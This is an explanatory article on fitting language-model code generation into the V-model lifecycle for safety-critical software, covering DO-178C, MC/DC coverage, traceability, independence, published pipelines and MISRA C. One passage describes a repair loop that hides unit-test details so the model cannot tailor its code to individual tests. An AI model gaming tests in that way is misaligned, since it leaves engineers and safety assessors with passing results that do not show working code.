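# Language models in the V-model lifecycle: assuring AI-written code in safety-critical software

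## What does the V-model demand of safety-critical software?

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. It moves aircraft control surfaces, applies car brakes, sets railway signals and meters drugs into patients. Engineers develop it under published standards that require a documented lifecycle with written evidence at every step, and they usually draw that lifecycle as a V. The left arm of this V-model goes from the needs of the whole system down to the source code. The right arm goes back up through tests of larger and larger assemblies, and each specification on the left has a matching verification step on the right.

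Large language models (LLMs, or language models) are AI systems that produce text, including program code, in response to a written instruction called a prompt. They already write much ordinary software, and engineers now propose to use them for the requirements, code, tests and reviews of safety-critical software. To judge those proposals, readers need to know what the lifecycle requires and why.

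### One small item, down the V and up again

This section uses the invented example of a routine that decides when an airliner raises its ground spoilers, the wing panels that destroy lift after touchdown so that the wheels can grip and brake. Raising them in flight could cause a crash. The steps below follow DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software; other industries follow similar steps under different names. Most of the detail comes from *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), which reconstructs the argument implicit in DO-178C objective by objective.

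Before the V begins, a safety assessment of the aircraft establishes how bad a failure of the spoiler function would be, which determines how much rigour the software needs. The developers also write plans for certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance.

The system requirements are at the top left of the V, for instance that the spoilers shall deploy automatically after touchdown and shall not deploy in flight. DO-178C takes these requirements as given and relies on a separate safety process to get them right.

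The software requirements come next. One of ours might be that the software shall command deployment if the pilot has armed the spoiler lever and either the landing gear senses weight or the wheels are spinning. The requirements document must come with a record of its review, showing that the requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and can each be traced to a source. Some requirements introduced at this stage have no parent, such as a rule to ignore any wheel-speed reading more than 50 milliseconds old. These are called derived requirements, and developers must send them to the safety assessors because nobody at the earlier stages has considered how they affect the hazards.

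The architecture divides the software into components and specifies what data and control pass between them. It also sets when the spoiler routine runs and where its inputs come from. If the design depends on partitioning, meaning barriers that stop a fault in one component from corrupting another, the team must show that the barriers hold.

Unit design specifies the routine in enough detail that a programmer can write the code without asking further questions. It defines three true-or-false inputs, one output, the logical expression that connects them, and the behaviour on an invalid input. DO-178C calls these statements low-level requirements. The programmer then writes the source code, and another review record shows that it complies with the unit design. A compiler turns the source code into the executable that will run on the aircraft's computer.

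The ascending side of the V begins with unit testing, in which testers set the three inputs and compare the output with what the unit design prescribes. The test cases, the procedures, the results and the trace data linking each test to a requirement must all be documented. The source of the expected result, called the test oracle, is the requirement in this scheme, never the code.

Integration testing combines the routine with neighbouring software components, then runs them on the real processor. It checks, for example, that the wheel speed arrives in the right units and on time. The tests must include both normal and abnormal inputs, and the evidence must show that the executable is compatible with its target computer.

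System validation is the last step, at the top right of the V. In *Foundations of Automotive Software*, Arthur, Becker and colleagues (2022) draw the usual distinction between verification, which shows that developers built the software right, and validation, which shows that they built it to the right requirement for its intended use and environment. Suppose the runway is so wet that the wheels skim across the water without spinning, while the remaining lift keeps weight off the landing gear. The routine could then satisfy every written requirement and still leave the spoilers down when the crew most needs them. No test derived from those requirements would reveal the mistake, but trials under realistic conditions might.

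The V describes how documents and tests depend on one another, not the order of work. Projects constantly go back and change things, and configuration management makes this tolerable by labelling versions, controlling changes and keeping an archive. Holloway and Graydon point out that without change control, a team would have to repeat every stage in full whenever a defect forced a change. The archive has to include the tools too, because a different compiler version may produce slightly different executable code from the same source.

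### The standards and their levels

Five standards recur in this field. DO-178C covers airborne software. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, derives from it. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, covers railway software. IEC 62304 sets out the lifecycle for medical device software.

These standards have less direct legal force than newcomers tend to expect. In Europe, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance on airborne software from the aviation safety regulator EASA, makes DO-178C an acceptable way of showing compliance with the airworthiness rules, but not the only way. An applicant may propose another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it. DO-178C contains objectives, activities that would meet them, and descriptions of the evidence, but only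 the objectives are binding. An applicant may substitute other activities with the authority's approval, which is why Holloway and Graydon left activities almost entirely out of their reconstruction. The objectives for source code concern its properties, such as compliance with the low-level requirements, far more than how it was produced.

The number of objectives that apply depends on the software's integrity level, a grade of rigour set by how bad a failure would be. IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, ISO 26262 has automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, and DO-178C has software levels A to E. The automotive and airborne letters run in opposite directions, so ASIL D is the strictest automotive grade, while Level D is the lightest airborne level that carries any objectives. The counts of objectives below come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. The coverage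 requirements come from *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), which was written for the previous edition, DO-178B, but DO-178C keeps the same coverage steps.

| Software level | Effect of failure | Objectives | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Statement and decision |
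| C | Major | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

The number of objectives rises most between Level D and Level C, where low-level requirements and source code reviews are introduced. Level B adds only seven objectives to Level C, but it also requires that someone independent carry out many of the checks. Holloway and Graydon interpret the differences at Level A as entirely a matter of confidence, since Level A requires stronger evidence for the same claim about the software.

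The other standards grade their demands similarly, though often as recommendations of varying strength. According to Qt, which sells testing tools, ISO 26262 recommends branch coverage (similar to decision coverage) at ASIL A and highly recommends it at ASIL B to D. For railway software, EN 50128 recommended branch coverage at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommended it at SIL 3 and 4.

### Structural coverage, worked on three conditions

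Structural coverage measures how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. The spoiler routine deploys the spoilers if *armed* and (*weight* or *spinning*). Each of the three inputs is a condition, and the whole expression is the routine's only decision.

Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement. Here, one test that sets *armed* and *weight* to true is enough, because the program then enters the branch and issues the command. Decision coverage requires the decision to come out both true and false, so a second test with the lever unarmed completes it. Neither test sets *spinning* to true, so a program that ignored the wheel sensors would pass both.

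Testing every combination of inputs would fully check a logical expression, but n true-or-false inputs require 2ⁿ tests. Three inputs need only eight tests, while 36 separate inputs need about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years to run at a hundred tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of logical expressions in five Level A airborne systems, in which the great majority had a single condition but two had 36 or more.

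Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is the compromise. The tests must show that each condition, by itself, can change the outcome of the decision. In the plainest form of the method this means finding, for each condition, a pair of tests that differ in that condition alone and give different results. The pairs can share tests, so n conditions usually need as few as n + 1 tests. Four suffice for the spoilers:

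| Test | Armed | Weight | Spinning | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in *armed*, tests 1 and 3 only in *weight*, and tests 3 and 4 only in *spinning*. The result changes within each pair.

MC/DC is strict, but it does not prove that code is correct. Suppose the programmer in this example misplaces the brackets and writes (*armed* and *weight*) or *spinning*. All four tests still pass, and they achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. But the faulty routine raises the spoilers whenever the wheels spin, even if the pilot has not armed them, and wheels keep spinning for a while after take-off. If the tester had replaced test 2 with a case in which only the wheels are spinning, the coverage would have been just as complete and the test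 would have exposed the fault. Whether MC/DC testing finds a fault therefore depends partly on which tests the tester picks and on whether the expected results come from the requirement.

The order of work matters for the same reason. Under DO-178B and DO-178C, testers write their tests from the requirements first and measure structural coverage afterwards. They then need to explain any code the tests did not reach. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the program. Writing extra tests from the code just to raise coverage defeats the purpose, because such tests cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement. Hayhurst and colleagues also quote official clarifications of DO-178B that warn that testers who start from the code naturally tend to take whatever it produces as the expected result.

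### Traceability, review and independence

Three duties run through the whole V, and most of the argument over language models concerns one or another of them.

Traceability means keeping trace links, which are recorded connections between each requirement and the corresponding design, code and tests, so that people can follow them in both directions. Engineers can trace down from the requirements to confirm that each one has been implemented and tested, or up from any piece of code to find out why it exists. Suppose the spoiler routine also contains a branch, left over from workshop trials, that raises the panels on a maintenance command. A downward search would miss the branch because no requirement leads to it, but an upward search would show that it has no corresponding requirement. Measuring structural coverage could also reveal the branch, because tests written from the requirements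 would probably never execute it. Unintended functions like this are the main reason DO-178C requires more than requirements-based tests.

In a review, a person checks a work product against stated criteria and records the result. Under DO-178C, every item of lifecycle data should be unambiguous, complete, verifiable, consistent, modifiable and traceable, and there are further criteria for requirements, design and code. Some of these criteria are imprecise. For example, reviewers must confirm that requirements are "accurate", but Holloway and Graydon found no definition of the word in DO-178C and had to assume that the parties would agree on one elsewhere.

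Companies therefore turn the general criteria into local rules that a reviewer or a tool can apply. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* describes such rules for software units written in Ada, a language common in safety-critical work, and its analysable subset SPARK. A checking tool flags any routine whose cyclomatic complexity (the number of separate paths through it) exceeds ten, unless a proof tool has already verified the routine. The developer must then simplify the flagged routine or write a justification, which a reviewer examines later. Much of the process is automatic, but people still check that the requirements are correct and complete.

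The engineering-software company Ansys explains in its guide to DO-178C that independence, in its basic form, means that the person who verifies an item did not produce it. At Level B, independence is required for, among other things, checking that the software requirements comply with the system requirements, checking that the source code complies with the low-level requirements, and measuring coverage. The purpose is to keep an author's misunderstanding from going unnoticed. Having a second person verify the work usually helps, but if the programmer and the tester have both misread the wheel-speed requirement in the same way, the test will pass. Full independence requires a checker who does not share the producer's errors, which cannot be confirmed from an organisation chart.

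### Why the evidence is about the process

This documentation gives only indirect evidence that a program works. Direct evidence would come from running the program long enough to measure how often it fails, which is impractical for the most critical functions. Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that, at a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies tested together would need about 114 years to produce a single expected failure. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise judged that scientific evidence can support only relatively modest claims of reliability.

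The standards therefore rely on indirect evidence. A team that has specified its software carefully, reviewed each step, tested against the requirements and explained every unexecuted line has had many chances to find its mistakes, so it seems reasonable to expect fewer to remain. Neither DO-178C nor its supporting material gives a figure for how many fewer. According to Holloway and Graydon, in most cases they also do not explain why meeting a given set of objectives should be enough. Where the reconstruction needed a reason, the two researchers often had to write little more than an assertion that the objectives suffice.

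This gap matters, although the industry has worked with it for decades. Engineers trust the process largely because of their experience using it on software that people wrote, or that conventional tools translated from people's designs. A language model may make different mistakes, in different places, from those that reviewers have learned to look for, and we cannot tell from past experience whether the same process removes them equally well.

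### Autocode and generated code

Automatic code generation in this field predates language models. In the 1980s control engineers began to draw their algorithms as block diagrams in tools such as Simulink, and by the end of the 1990s, as Arthur and colleagues recount, code generators could turn those diagrams into source code efficient enough for production cars. Such a diagram is called a design model, a description of the software precise enough to run in simulation, and the code generated from it is called autocode. MISRA (2025), a consortium of manufacturers, suppliers and academics that publishes coding guidelines, compares this translation to compilation, in which fixed rules turn a higher-level description into a lower-level one.

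Autocode can still be wrong. MISRA warns that a generator may produce code with undefined behaviour because of the features used in the diagram, the user's settings or the generator's own programming, and concludes that similar criteria can apply to autocode as to handwritten code. Engineers do have a good reference for checking autocode, which is the design model. In back-to-back testing, they run the same test cases on the model and the code and compare the results. For the spoilers they could run all eight input combinations through both, and any disagreement would point to a fault in the translation or its settings. ISO 26262 allows teams to do unit and integration testing on the design model, and requires back-to-back testing to support the step to code. MathWorks, the maker of Simulink, also advises measuring coverage of both the model and the code, to show that the generator has added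 no functionality. These checks don't reveal errors in the diagram, which the generator will reproduce in the code.

A language model has no such fixed rules of translation. Given a prompt, it assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text, selects one, appends it and repeats. In ordinary use the selection is partly random, so the same prompt may yield different programs each time. An operator can reduce this variation by removing the random element and freezing the model version. The same prompt will then yield the same code, but that code may still be wrong, and a slight rewording of the prompt may still yield something quite different.

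An English prompt poses a deeper difficulty because it can be ambiguous and cannot be run in simulation. For example, "Raise the spoilers once the aircraft has landed" does not specify what counts as having landed. Back-to-back testing of generated code (the term here for source code written by a language model) therefore has nothing to compare the code with unless engineers supply a reference. They could give the language model a design model to translate, and the test would then work as usual. But a good result would be evidence about that piece of code only. A conventional generator applies the same rules every time, so evidence about one version of the tool carries over between projects. Vendors can offer this evidence when a customer has to qualify the tool, which means showing that its output can be trusted without a full check. Ansys, for example, sells the generator for its SCADE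 design language with a qualification kit.

### A tool in development, or a part of the product

AI can also enter a safety-critical system as a component that runs in the finished product, such as a car's neural network for recognising pedestrians. Arthur and colleagues describe automated driving systems in which engineers supply training data and a goal, and the software tunes itself. Such a component's behaviour depends on numerical parameters that nobody wrote line by line, and an engineer cannot trace an individual parameter to a requirement or usefully review it. MC/DC is also of little use, since a network may contain hardly any branching code to cover.

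When a language model is used only as a development tool, the aircraft or car runs ordinary software, not the model. Engineers can read, trace, test and freeze the source code before anyone depends on it. If the model misreads the spoiler requirement, a reviewer or a test can still find the mistake in the code. The aircraft's computer will also execute the same instructions on every flight, even if the model would give a different answer when prompted again.

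## How do published proposals fit language models into the lifecycle?

Published proposals for using a language model as a development tool differ widely in what the model writes, which checks its output must pass, and what a person must approve before work continues. Most come from university groups and software companies. A few have produced code that ran in a driving simulator or on a test bench, but none reports a certified product.

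### V-Bounce: less coding, more checking

*The AI-Native Software Development Lifecycle* (Hymel, 2024) proposed one of the earliest schemes, V-Bounce. It rests on three assumptions: code generation will become almost instant and almost free, people will program mainly in natural language, and engineers will move from writing software to verifying it. The team therefore spends only a short time on implementation, at the bottom of the V (the "bounce"), and uses the time it saves for requirements, architecture and validation.

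In every phase, AI turns the input into a draft, a person reviews it, AI revises it, and the person approves the result. The system also stores what it has learned for later phases. As an engineer enters a requirement, AI writes tests for it and flags vague wording, such as a requirement that a system process orders "quickly". The requirement and its tests appear together, so each test already has a trace link, which Hymel calls traceability by design.

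The economic argument is that code costs $12 per line from an engineer and a fraction of a cent per line from a language model. The $12 is an engineer's full daily cost divided by the 100 lines they commit each day, so it includes the thinking, discussion and review behind those lines, while the language model's figure covers only generation. Where every line also needs reviews, tests and trace links, cheaper coding saves a smaller share of the total cost.

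Tests are also less independent when one system interprets the requirement, writes the code and writes the test. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns that code and tests from the same language-model context may share assumptions or errors, and recommends that people approve important changes. Hymel acknowledges that nobody had yet implemented V-Bounce across a whole lifecycle.

*Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation* (2025) takes the V more literally. It assigns the work to separate AI agents, including a designer, a developer and one agent each for unit, integration and acceptance testing. Using separate agents doesn't make the testers independent if all the agents run on the same language model. One of the study's quality measures is the number of bugs that AI detected per test case, which could be low because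 the code has few bugs or because the AI missed them.

### A pipeline for adaptive cruise control

*Generating Automotive Code* (Kirchner and Knoll, 2025) describes a working pipeline built at the Technical University of Munich. Kirchner and Knoll used it to generate an adaptive cruise control, the function that keeps a car at a safe distance behind the one in front.

The engineer's main job is to write two specifications. The design specification lists the inputs, the outputs and the conditions that must hold before and after the function runs. The behaviour specification gives simple mathematical criteria for how the car should drive. Kirchner and Knoll took their minimum-distance rule from ISO 15622, the performance standard for adaptive cruise control. The distance must be at least the larger of a fixed minimum and the car's speed multiplied by a minimum time gap. They added a normal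 following distance of 10 metres and a limit of 5 m/s² on acceleration and braking outside emergencies.

A language model then writes the function in C++. Kirchner and Knoll chose Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which is small enough to run on a company's own computers, because car makers are reluctant to send confidential specifications elsewhere. The code goes through four checks in order. If it fails one, the pipeline returns an error report and the best earlier attempt, and the language model tries again. The report omits the details of unit-test failures so that the model cannot tailor its code to individual tests. Similar feedback loops are also appearing in industry. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026) lists compiler feedback and human supervision among the emerging practices of embedded-software teams.

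Code that passes all four checks moves to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where it controls the throttle and brakes of a simulated car. A monitoring program reads the vehicles' true positions from the simulator and compares the car's behaviour with the specification. The car in front moves unpredictably, which makes it harder to tailor the code to one scenario.

Kirchner and Knoll ran the whole process three times. On average it took 16.3 iterations to get through the four checks:

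| Check | What it looks for | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The main function has the expected name and place | 2 |
| Compilation | The C++ compiler accepts the code | 2 |
| Static analysis | Likely faults and breaches of MISRA rules | 4.3 |
| Unit tests | Outputs match the specification | 8 |

All three versions kept about 10 metres behind the car in front, mostly between 8 and 12, and stayed within the braking limit even in emergencies. This shows that the loop can produce a plausible controller. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is far weaker than today's best language models, so the number of iterations it needed is a poor guide to how many a team would need now.

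The study leaves out much of what a safety assessor would ask for. It reports no structural coverage, no comparison with a handwritten controller, no human review of the generated code and no test in a real car. Kirchner and Knoll leave mathematical proof of correctness to future work, whereas systems such as spec2code and FORGE make proof part of the process.

The repair loop also makes the unit tests weaker evidence that the code is correct, because it discards every attempt that fails them. A fault that the tests cannot detect is as likely to survive on the sixteenth attempt as on the first. A team could reduce this problem by holding back a second set of tests that the loop never runs.

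The loop also cannot repair a poor specification. For example, with a minimum time gap of one second, a following distance of 10 metres satisfies the clearance rule only up to 36 km/h. Someone still has to decide whether 10 metres is a sensible target for the speeds the car will travel at. This is validation, which in this pipeline depends on the person who writes the specification.

### A design model between text and code

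In Kirchner and Knoll's pipeline, engineers have to read C++ to find out how the language model interpreted the specification. Other work from the same Munich group puts a design model between the specification and the code, so that people and conventional tools can check the interpretation earlier.

In *Automating Automotive Software Development*, Pan, Song and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o derive the design model from written requirements, reusing existing software components where possible. The model is an event chain, a list of processing steps with defined inputs and outputs. For automatic emergency braking, the steps are to detect an object, calculate the time to collision, decide whether to brake and send the command to the brakes.

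The process then splits in two. On one path, GPT-4o writes a self-contained piece of Python for each step that doesn't yet exist. On the other, it expresses the event chain as a formal design model that must fit a fixed schema. A checking tool can test the design model against constraints, such as every component having at least one input and one output. A conventional generator then uses the design model to produce the code that connects the components.

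The connecting code is therefore autocode. Mismatched interfaces should be rare, so testers can concentrate on whether each component behaves correctly. Pan and colleagues ran the result in CARLA as a proof of concept.

Petrovic, Kroth and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Empowered Event-Chain Driven Code Generation for ADAS in SDV systems*, tried the method on physical hardware with CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company. In their example, which was simpler than braking, the vehicle had to switch on its hazard lights when a camera or laser sensor detected a pedestrian. Before the language model wrote any code, a tool checked that detection came before the lights in the event chain and that the reaction would take no more than 90 milliseconds. The model then wrote C++, which ran on a modified Volkswagen ID. Buzz on a test bench.

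The 90-millisecond check compares the limit with an estimate in the event chain, so the finished program still has to be timed. The language model also translates the engineer's written rules into commands for the checking tool. If it turned 90 milliseconds into 900, the tool would apply the wrong limit. Pan and colleagues likewise use a language model to write the formal constraints. A fixed checker produces the same result every time, but someone has to confirm that it applies the intended rule.

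*LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) reverses the process. A language model extracts event chains from existing Python code, and a tool checks them against safety rules. The experiment used three faulty braking programs: one accelerated the car towards a detected pedestrian, one relied on a sensor the car didn't have, and one braked before detecting anyone. Over ten runs per program, the method found the faults in 90%, 90% and 100% of runs with GPT-5, and in 70%, 80% and 80% with the smaller Llama 3.3 70B. Ten runs on one program mainly measure how repeatable the analysis is. The experiment gives no rate of false alarms because all three programs were faulty.

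*AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (Petrovic and Knoll, 2026) combines these pieces in a tool chain that runs from requirements to code. It demonstrates an emergency braking function following UN Regulation No. 152, which sets requirements for such systems. Its results for individual steps are more informative than the demonstration.

In one test, four language models wrote formal design models for 26 cases. When they wrote the complex file format directly, at most 20% of the files were valid, even after manual repair. When they wrote a simpler list of elements and a conventional compiler converted it, every file was valid. However, only about 93% of the content that GPT-4o generated was semantically accurate, so a valid file could still describe the system incorrectly.

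Results were more uneven when GPT-4o set up driving simulations from written requirements. With the best prompting method, it configured the vehicle and its sensors correctly on the first attempt 80% of the time, but shuffling related requirements reduced this to 10%. For scenarios with a moving pedestrian, it produced no fully correct set-up in ten attempts.

Across all the uses they evaluated, Petrovic and Knoll report that around 80% of results were usable for language models that run locally, and 90% or more for commercial ones. If five successive steps each succeeded 90% of the time, independently and with no corrections, only 59% of runs would succeed at all five. This is a good reason to have checkpoints, though each one needs a person or tool that can recognise the error.

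Petrovic and Knoll also conclude that their approach speeds up development at least tenfold. They cite tasks that fall from hours or days to minutes, but they don't report a timed comparison with an engineering team or how long people would need to review the output. That review may be much of the remaining work.

### Requirements, state machine, pseudocode, code

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycle-Aware code generation*, tested whether intermediate steps improve the code. Their system turns a short request into detailed requirements, then a state machine, then pseudocode and finally Python. A state machine describes the modes a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The spoiler function, for instance, might have the states disarmed, armed and deployed. Pseudocode sets out the program's logic without the exact grammar of a programming language.

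The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) several small language models on examples of the whole sequence. Some examples came from DO-185B, an avionics standard, and others from software projects and commercial tools. GPT-4o wrote many of the missing pieces, and people screened the results.

Xing and colleagues evaluated the final code with CodeBLEU, which scores a program from 0 to 1 on how closely its wording, grammatical structure and data flow match those of a reference version. CodeBLEU does not run the program, so it can give a high score to code with one wrong comparison sign and a low score to a correct program that solves the problem differently. The reported improvement in "correctness" of up to 75% from fine-tuning is therefore an improvement in similarity to the reference code.

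The table compares direct generation with the staged process. The values for direct generation follow from the differences that the paper reports.

| Language model | Direct | Staged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, fine-tuned | 0.241 | 0.297 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, fine-tuned | 0.238 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.252 | 0.292 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.267 | 0.309 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.243 | 0.298 |
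| GPT-4o-mini | 0.248 | 0.274 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.221 | 0.137 |

Staging raised the scores of every fine-tuned language model and most of the others, but sharply lowered GPT-3.5's score. The paper's headline comparison, in which the fine-tuned 1.3B language model leads DeepSeek-R1 by 11.2%, is less fair because only the smaller model used the intermediate steps. When both used them, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher.

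Xing and colleagues also removed one step at a time from the training of Qwen2.5-7B. The score fell by 7.1% without the state machine, 5.3% without the requirements and 3.7% without the pseudocode. This suggests the state machine matters most, but the evidence is thin. Changing only the amount of training data moved the score by up to 3.4%, almost as much as removing the pseudocode.

For safety-critical work, the intermediate documents may be more valuable than the higher scores, because an engineer could correct a wrong state machine before any code is written. The experiment had no engineer to make such corrections, and Xing and colleagues warn that mistakes in the early steps can spread and grow in the later ones.

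### AI drafts, scripts check the links

Spec Kit Community's *V-Model Extension Pack for Spec Kit*, a scheme by software practitioners, starts from the documents that regulators expect. It is a free, independently maintained addition to GitHub's toolkit for developing software from written specifications. Version 0.7.0 has 17 commands that cover the V from requirements to unit tests, along with hazard analysis and audit reports.

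An engineer begins with a specification in ordinary language. AI drafts numbered requirements from it, and the engineer reviews, corrects and approves them. AI then drafts acceptance tests, each with a number that ties it to a requirement, and the engineer reviews those too. The process repeats for the system design, the architecture and the individual units.

Scripts, which are conventional programs with fixed rules, check the links. They list requirements without tests and tests without requirements, calculate requirement coverage and build the traceability tables. In the mode intended for regulated work, they also stop the process if a document lacks the status "Approved". Version control keeps a history of every change. The V-Model Extension Pack documentation justifies this division of work by arguing that an AI that both produced and judged the traceability table would be checking its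 own work.

The scripts work well only within narrow limits. If AI drafts the rule about old wheel-speed readings with a limit of 500 milliseconds instead of 50, and then writes a matching test, the scripts still report complete coverage because both items have the right ID numbers. The documentation gives a similar example and relies on the human reviewer to notice the mistake. But the "Approved" status doesn't show how carefully anyone read the document.

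The V-Model Extension Pack's page on aviation, *DO-178C Traceability*, claims that this arrangement provides the independence the standard requires, because the reviewer is independent of the AI and the script is independent of both. This is doubtful if the reviewer also wrote the specification and the prompts. The script's independence is useful, but the script cannot check whether a requirement is right.

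Nobody appears to have evaluated the extension on a real project. Its developers report 886 tests of the scripts, 89 checks of document structure, 53 evaluations that use a language model as judge and 32 end-to-end tests. These concern the extension itself and do not show that a team using it would make fewer errors than one working by hand, or that a certification authority would accept the resulting evidence.

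Users can also bypass the checks in a "hybrid" mode meant for prototypes, by passing the extension's task list to Spec Kit's ordinary coding command. According to the documentation, such a build is not evidence of compliance, even if its documents look good. The developers plan to make these builds automatically detectable in the next version.

### Ranking uses by risk

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) grades each use of a language model by its autonomy and impact, because few teams would want the same controls for a summary of meeting notes as for a brake controller.

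Their scale of autonomy has four levels. An *assisted* user gets help with their own material. At the *guided* level, the language model makes suggestions and a person must confirm each one. At the *supervised* level, it carries out a task such as drafting test cases while people monitor it. At the *fully automated* level, its output goes into use without human checking. Impact is low if an error would be minor or reversible, medium if it could spread into later work, and high if the output directly influences the system's design or behaviour. Together the two scales give four levels of risk:

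| Risk | Typical use | Recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Help with documentation, information retrieval | Normal quality management and a human plausibility check |
| Low | Summaries, checks of requirements | Continuous monitoring and explanations of the output |
| Medium | Drafting requirements, designs or test cases | Explicit validation and human confirmation |
| High | Output that directly affects control logic or verification results | Comprehensive validation, fallback mechanisms and a structured assurance process |

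In one worked example, a language model checks requirements and suggests better wording. The framework classes this use as guided, because an engineer must approve every change, and its impact as medium, because requirements affect later work. It rates the risk as low. Kirchner and Knoll's pipeline would presumably rank as high risk, since it produces control logic with little human involvement.

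The low rating for the requirements checker is based on the assumption that approval gives the engineer real control. This is true when the tool makes a bad suggestion, because the engineer can see and reject it. But if the tool overlooks a contradiction between two requirements, it makes no suggestion, so the engineer has nothing to approve. Otten and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely too heavily on such tools and that their framework still needs validation.

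*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) classifies uses by impact and autonomy, and also by the observability of the artifact, which could help here. A short unit test is easy to observe because a reviewer can read all of it, but checking a report that 4,000 requirements contain no contradictions could mean repeating the search. An error in the report would be much harder to catch, even though the two uses might have the same autonomy and impact.

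Thomas and Wagner also compare the safeguards for language models with those for conventional engineering tools, and discuss the psychology of trust. They worry about excessive reliance on language models and about engineers who reject them without good reason. A ranking scheme could help with both problems if teams applied it consistently, though assessors may well disagree about how observable an artifact is.

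In *Agentic Agile-V*, Koch (2026) ties the required evidence more directly to risk, using four levels that run from throwaway prototypes to high-assurance work. Medical software, firmware and safety-related behaviour belong to the top level, which calls for traceable requirements, independent tests, an audit record and explicit human sign-off, plus simulation, formal checks or hardware tests where they apply. Unlike Otten and colleagues, Koch sets the level by the kind of work rather than by how much freedom the AI has, so a team cannot lower the requirements for safety-related code by adding an approval step.

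Koch also advises against letting AI write code directly from a long conversation, because the conversation may contain outdated assumptions and reviewers cannot easily tell which instruction led to which change. Koch recommends that a person first approve a short written brief that states the task, its limits and the evidence required. Koch bases the scheme on a review of earlier research and reports no experiment with it.

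### How the proposals compare

In the table below, "addresses" means that a proposal describes a way to meet the demand, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. "Names" means that the proposal mentions the subject or claims a benefit but doesn't develop a method. The table leaves out the two risk rankings because they grade uses of language models and don't prescribe a development process.

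| Proposal | Certification | Traceability | Review | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Bounce, Hymel | Names: AI could check compliance | Addresses: AI writes linked tests with each requirement | Addresses: a person reviews and approves each phase | Names: a second AI agent checks the first |
| Cruise-control pipeline, Kirchner and Knoll | Names: cites ISO 26262, but tests driving behaviour only | Not covered | Not covered for generated code | Addresses in part: conventional tools and a simulator check the code |
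| Munich design models, Petrovic and Knoll | Addresses in part: derives braking tests from UN Regulation No. 152 | Addresses: design models record the steps from text to code | Names: engineers can inspect and refine the diagrams | Addresses in part: fixed tools do the checking, but AI writes some of the rules |
| Staged generation, Xing and colleagues | Names: uses an avionics standard as training material | Names: produces a sequence of documents, but does not test the links | Names: engineers could correct each step | Not covered |
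| Spec Kit Community extension | Addresses: maps its documents to three safety standards | Addresses: scripts check every link | Addresses: a person must approve each document | Names: claims that human review is sufficient |
| Agentic Agile-V, Koch | Names: requires a record for auditors | Addresses: requires traceable requirements for high-assurance work | Addresses: requires an approved brief and final sign-off | Names: requires independent tests |

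## How good is generated code by safety-critical standards?

Researchers have judged generated code mostly by how often it breaks a coding standard, because a tool can count the violations automatically. Fewer have tested whether the same code works, and code that does well on one measure often does poorly on the other.

### What MISRA C forbids, and why

A coding standard is a set of rules for how programmers use a programming language. The best known in safety-critical work is MISRA C, which has a counterpart for C++. MISRA C began in the car industry in 1998, and MISRA says the rail, aerospace, military and medical industries have since adopted it. DO-178C requires developers to define and follow a coding standard, but it does not prescribe a particular language or style, as Umer (2025) notes in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*.

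Engineers like C for embedded computers because it is fast, gives direct access to the hardware and has a compiler for almost every processor. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2018), in *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development*, explain what this costs. To let compilers translate each operation into whatever the processor does fastest, the C language leaves the results of some operations undefined. This is one of their examples:

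```
uint32_t i = 1;
i = i << 32;
```

The second line shifts the 32-bit number 1 left by 32 places. Intel processors since the 286 use only the last five bits of the shift distance, so they treat 32 as 0 and leave the number at 1 instead of the expected zero. Another processor may push the 1 off the end and give zero. MISRA C rule 12.2 therefore requires the shift distance to be smaller than the width of the number.

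Other rules ban features that are well defined but easy to misuse or hard to analyse. For instance, functions may not call themselves, and programs may not use C's standard functions for allocating memory at run time. SciTools' *MISRA C 2025* lists 223 rules in the current edition: 22 mandatory, 154 required and 47 advisory. Developers may never break a mandatory rule. They may break a required rule if they record a formal justification, called a deviation, and they should follow advisory rules as far as is practical.

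Static analysis tools, also called rule checkers, do most of the checking by examining source code without running it. ISO 26262 highly recommends static analysis at every ASIL, according to a table reproduced by exida, a safety consultancy. The tool vendor Parasoft reports that MISRA holds code from language models to the same standard as handwritten code.

A rule checker cannot settle every case. If the shift distance comes from a sensor, the tool may be unable to determine whether that distance can reach 32. It must then either give no warning and risk missing a violation, or give one that may be false. Bagnara and colleagues counted 40 guidelines, out of 173 at the time, that depend in this way on what the program does when it runs.

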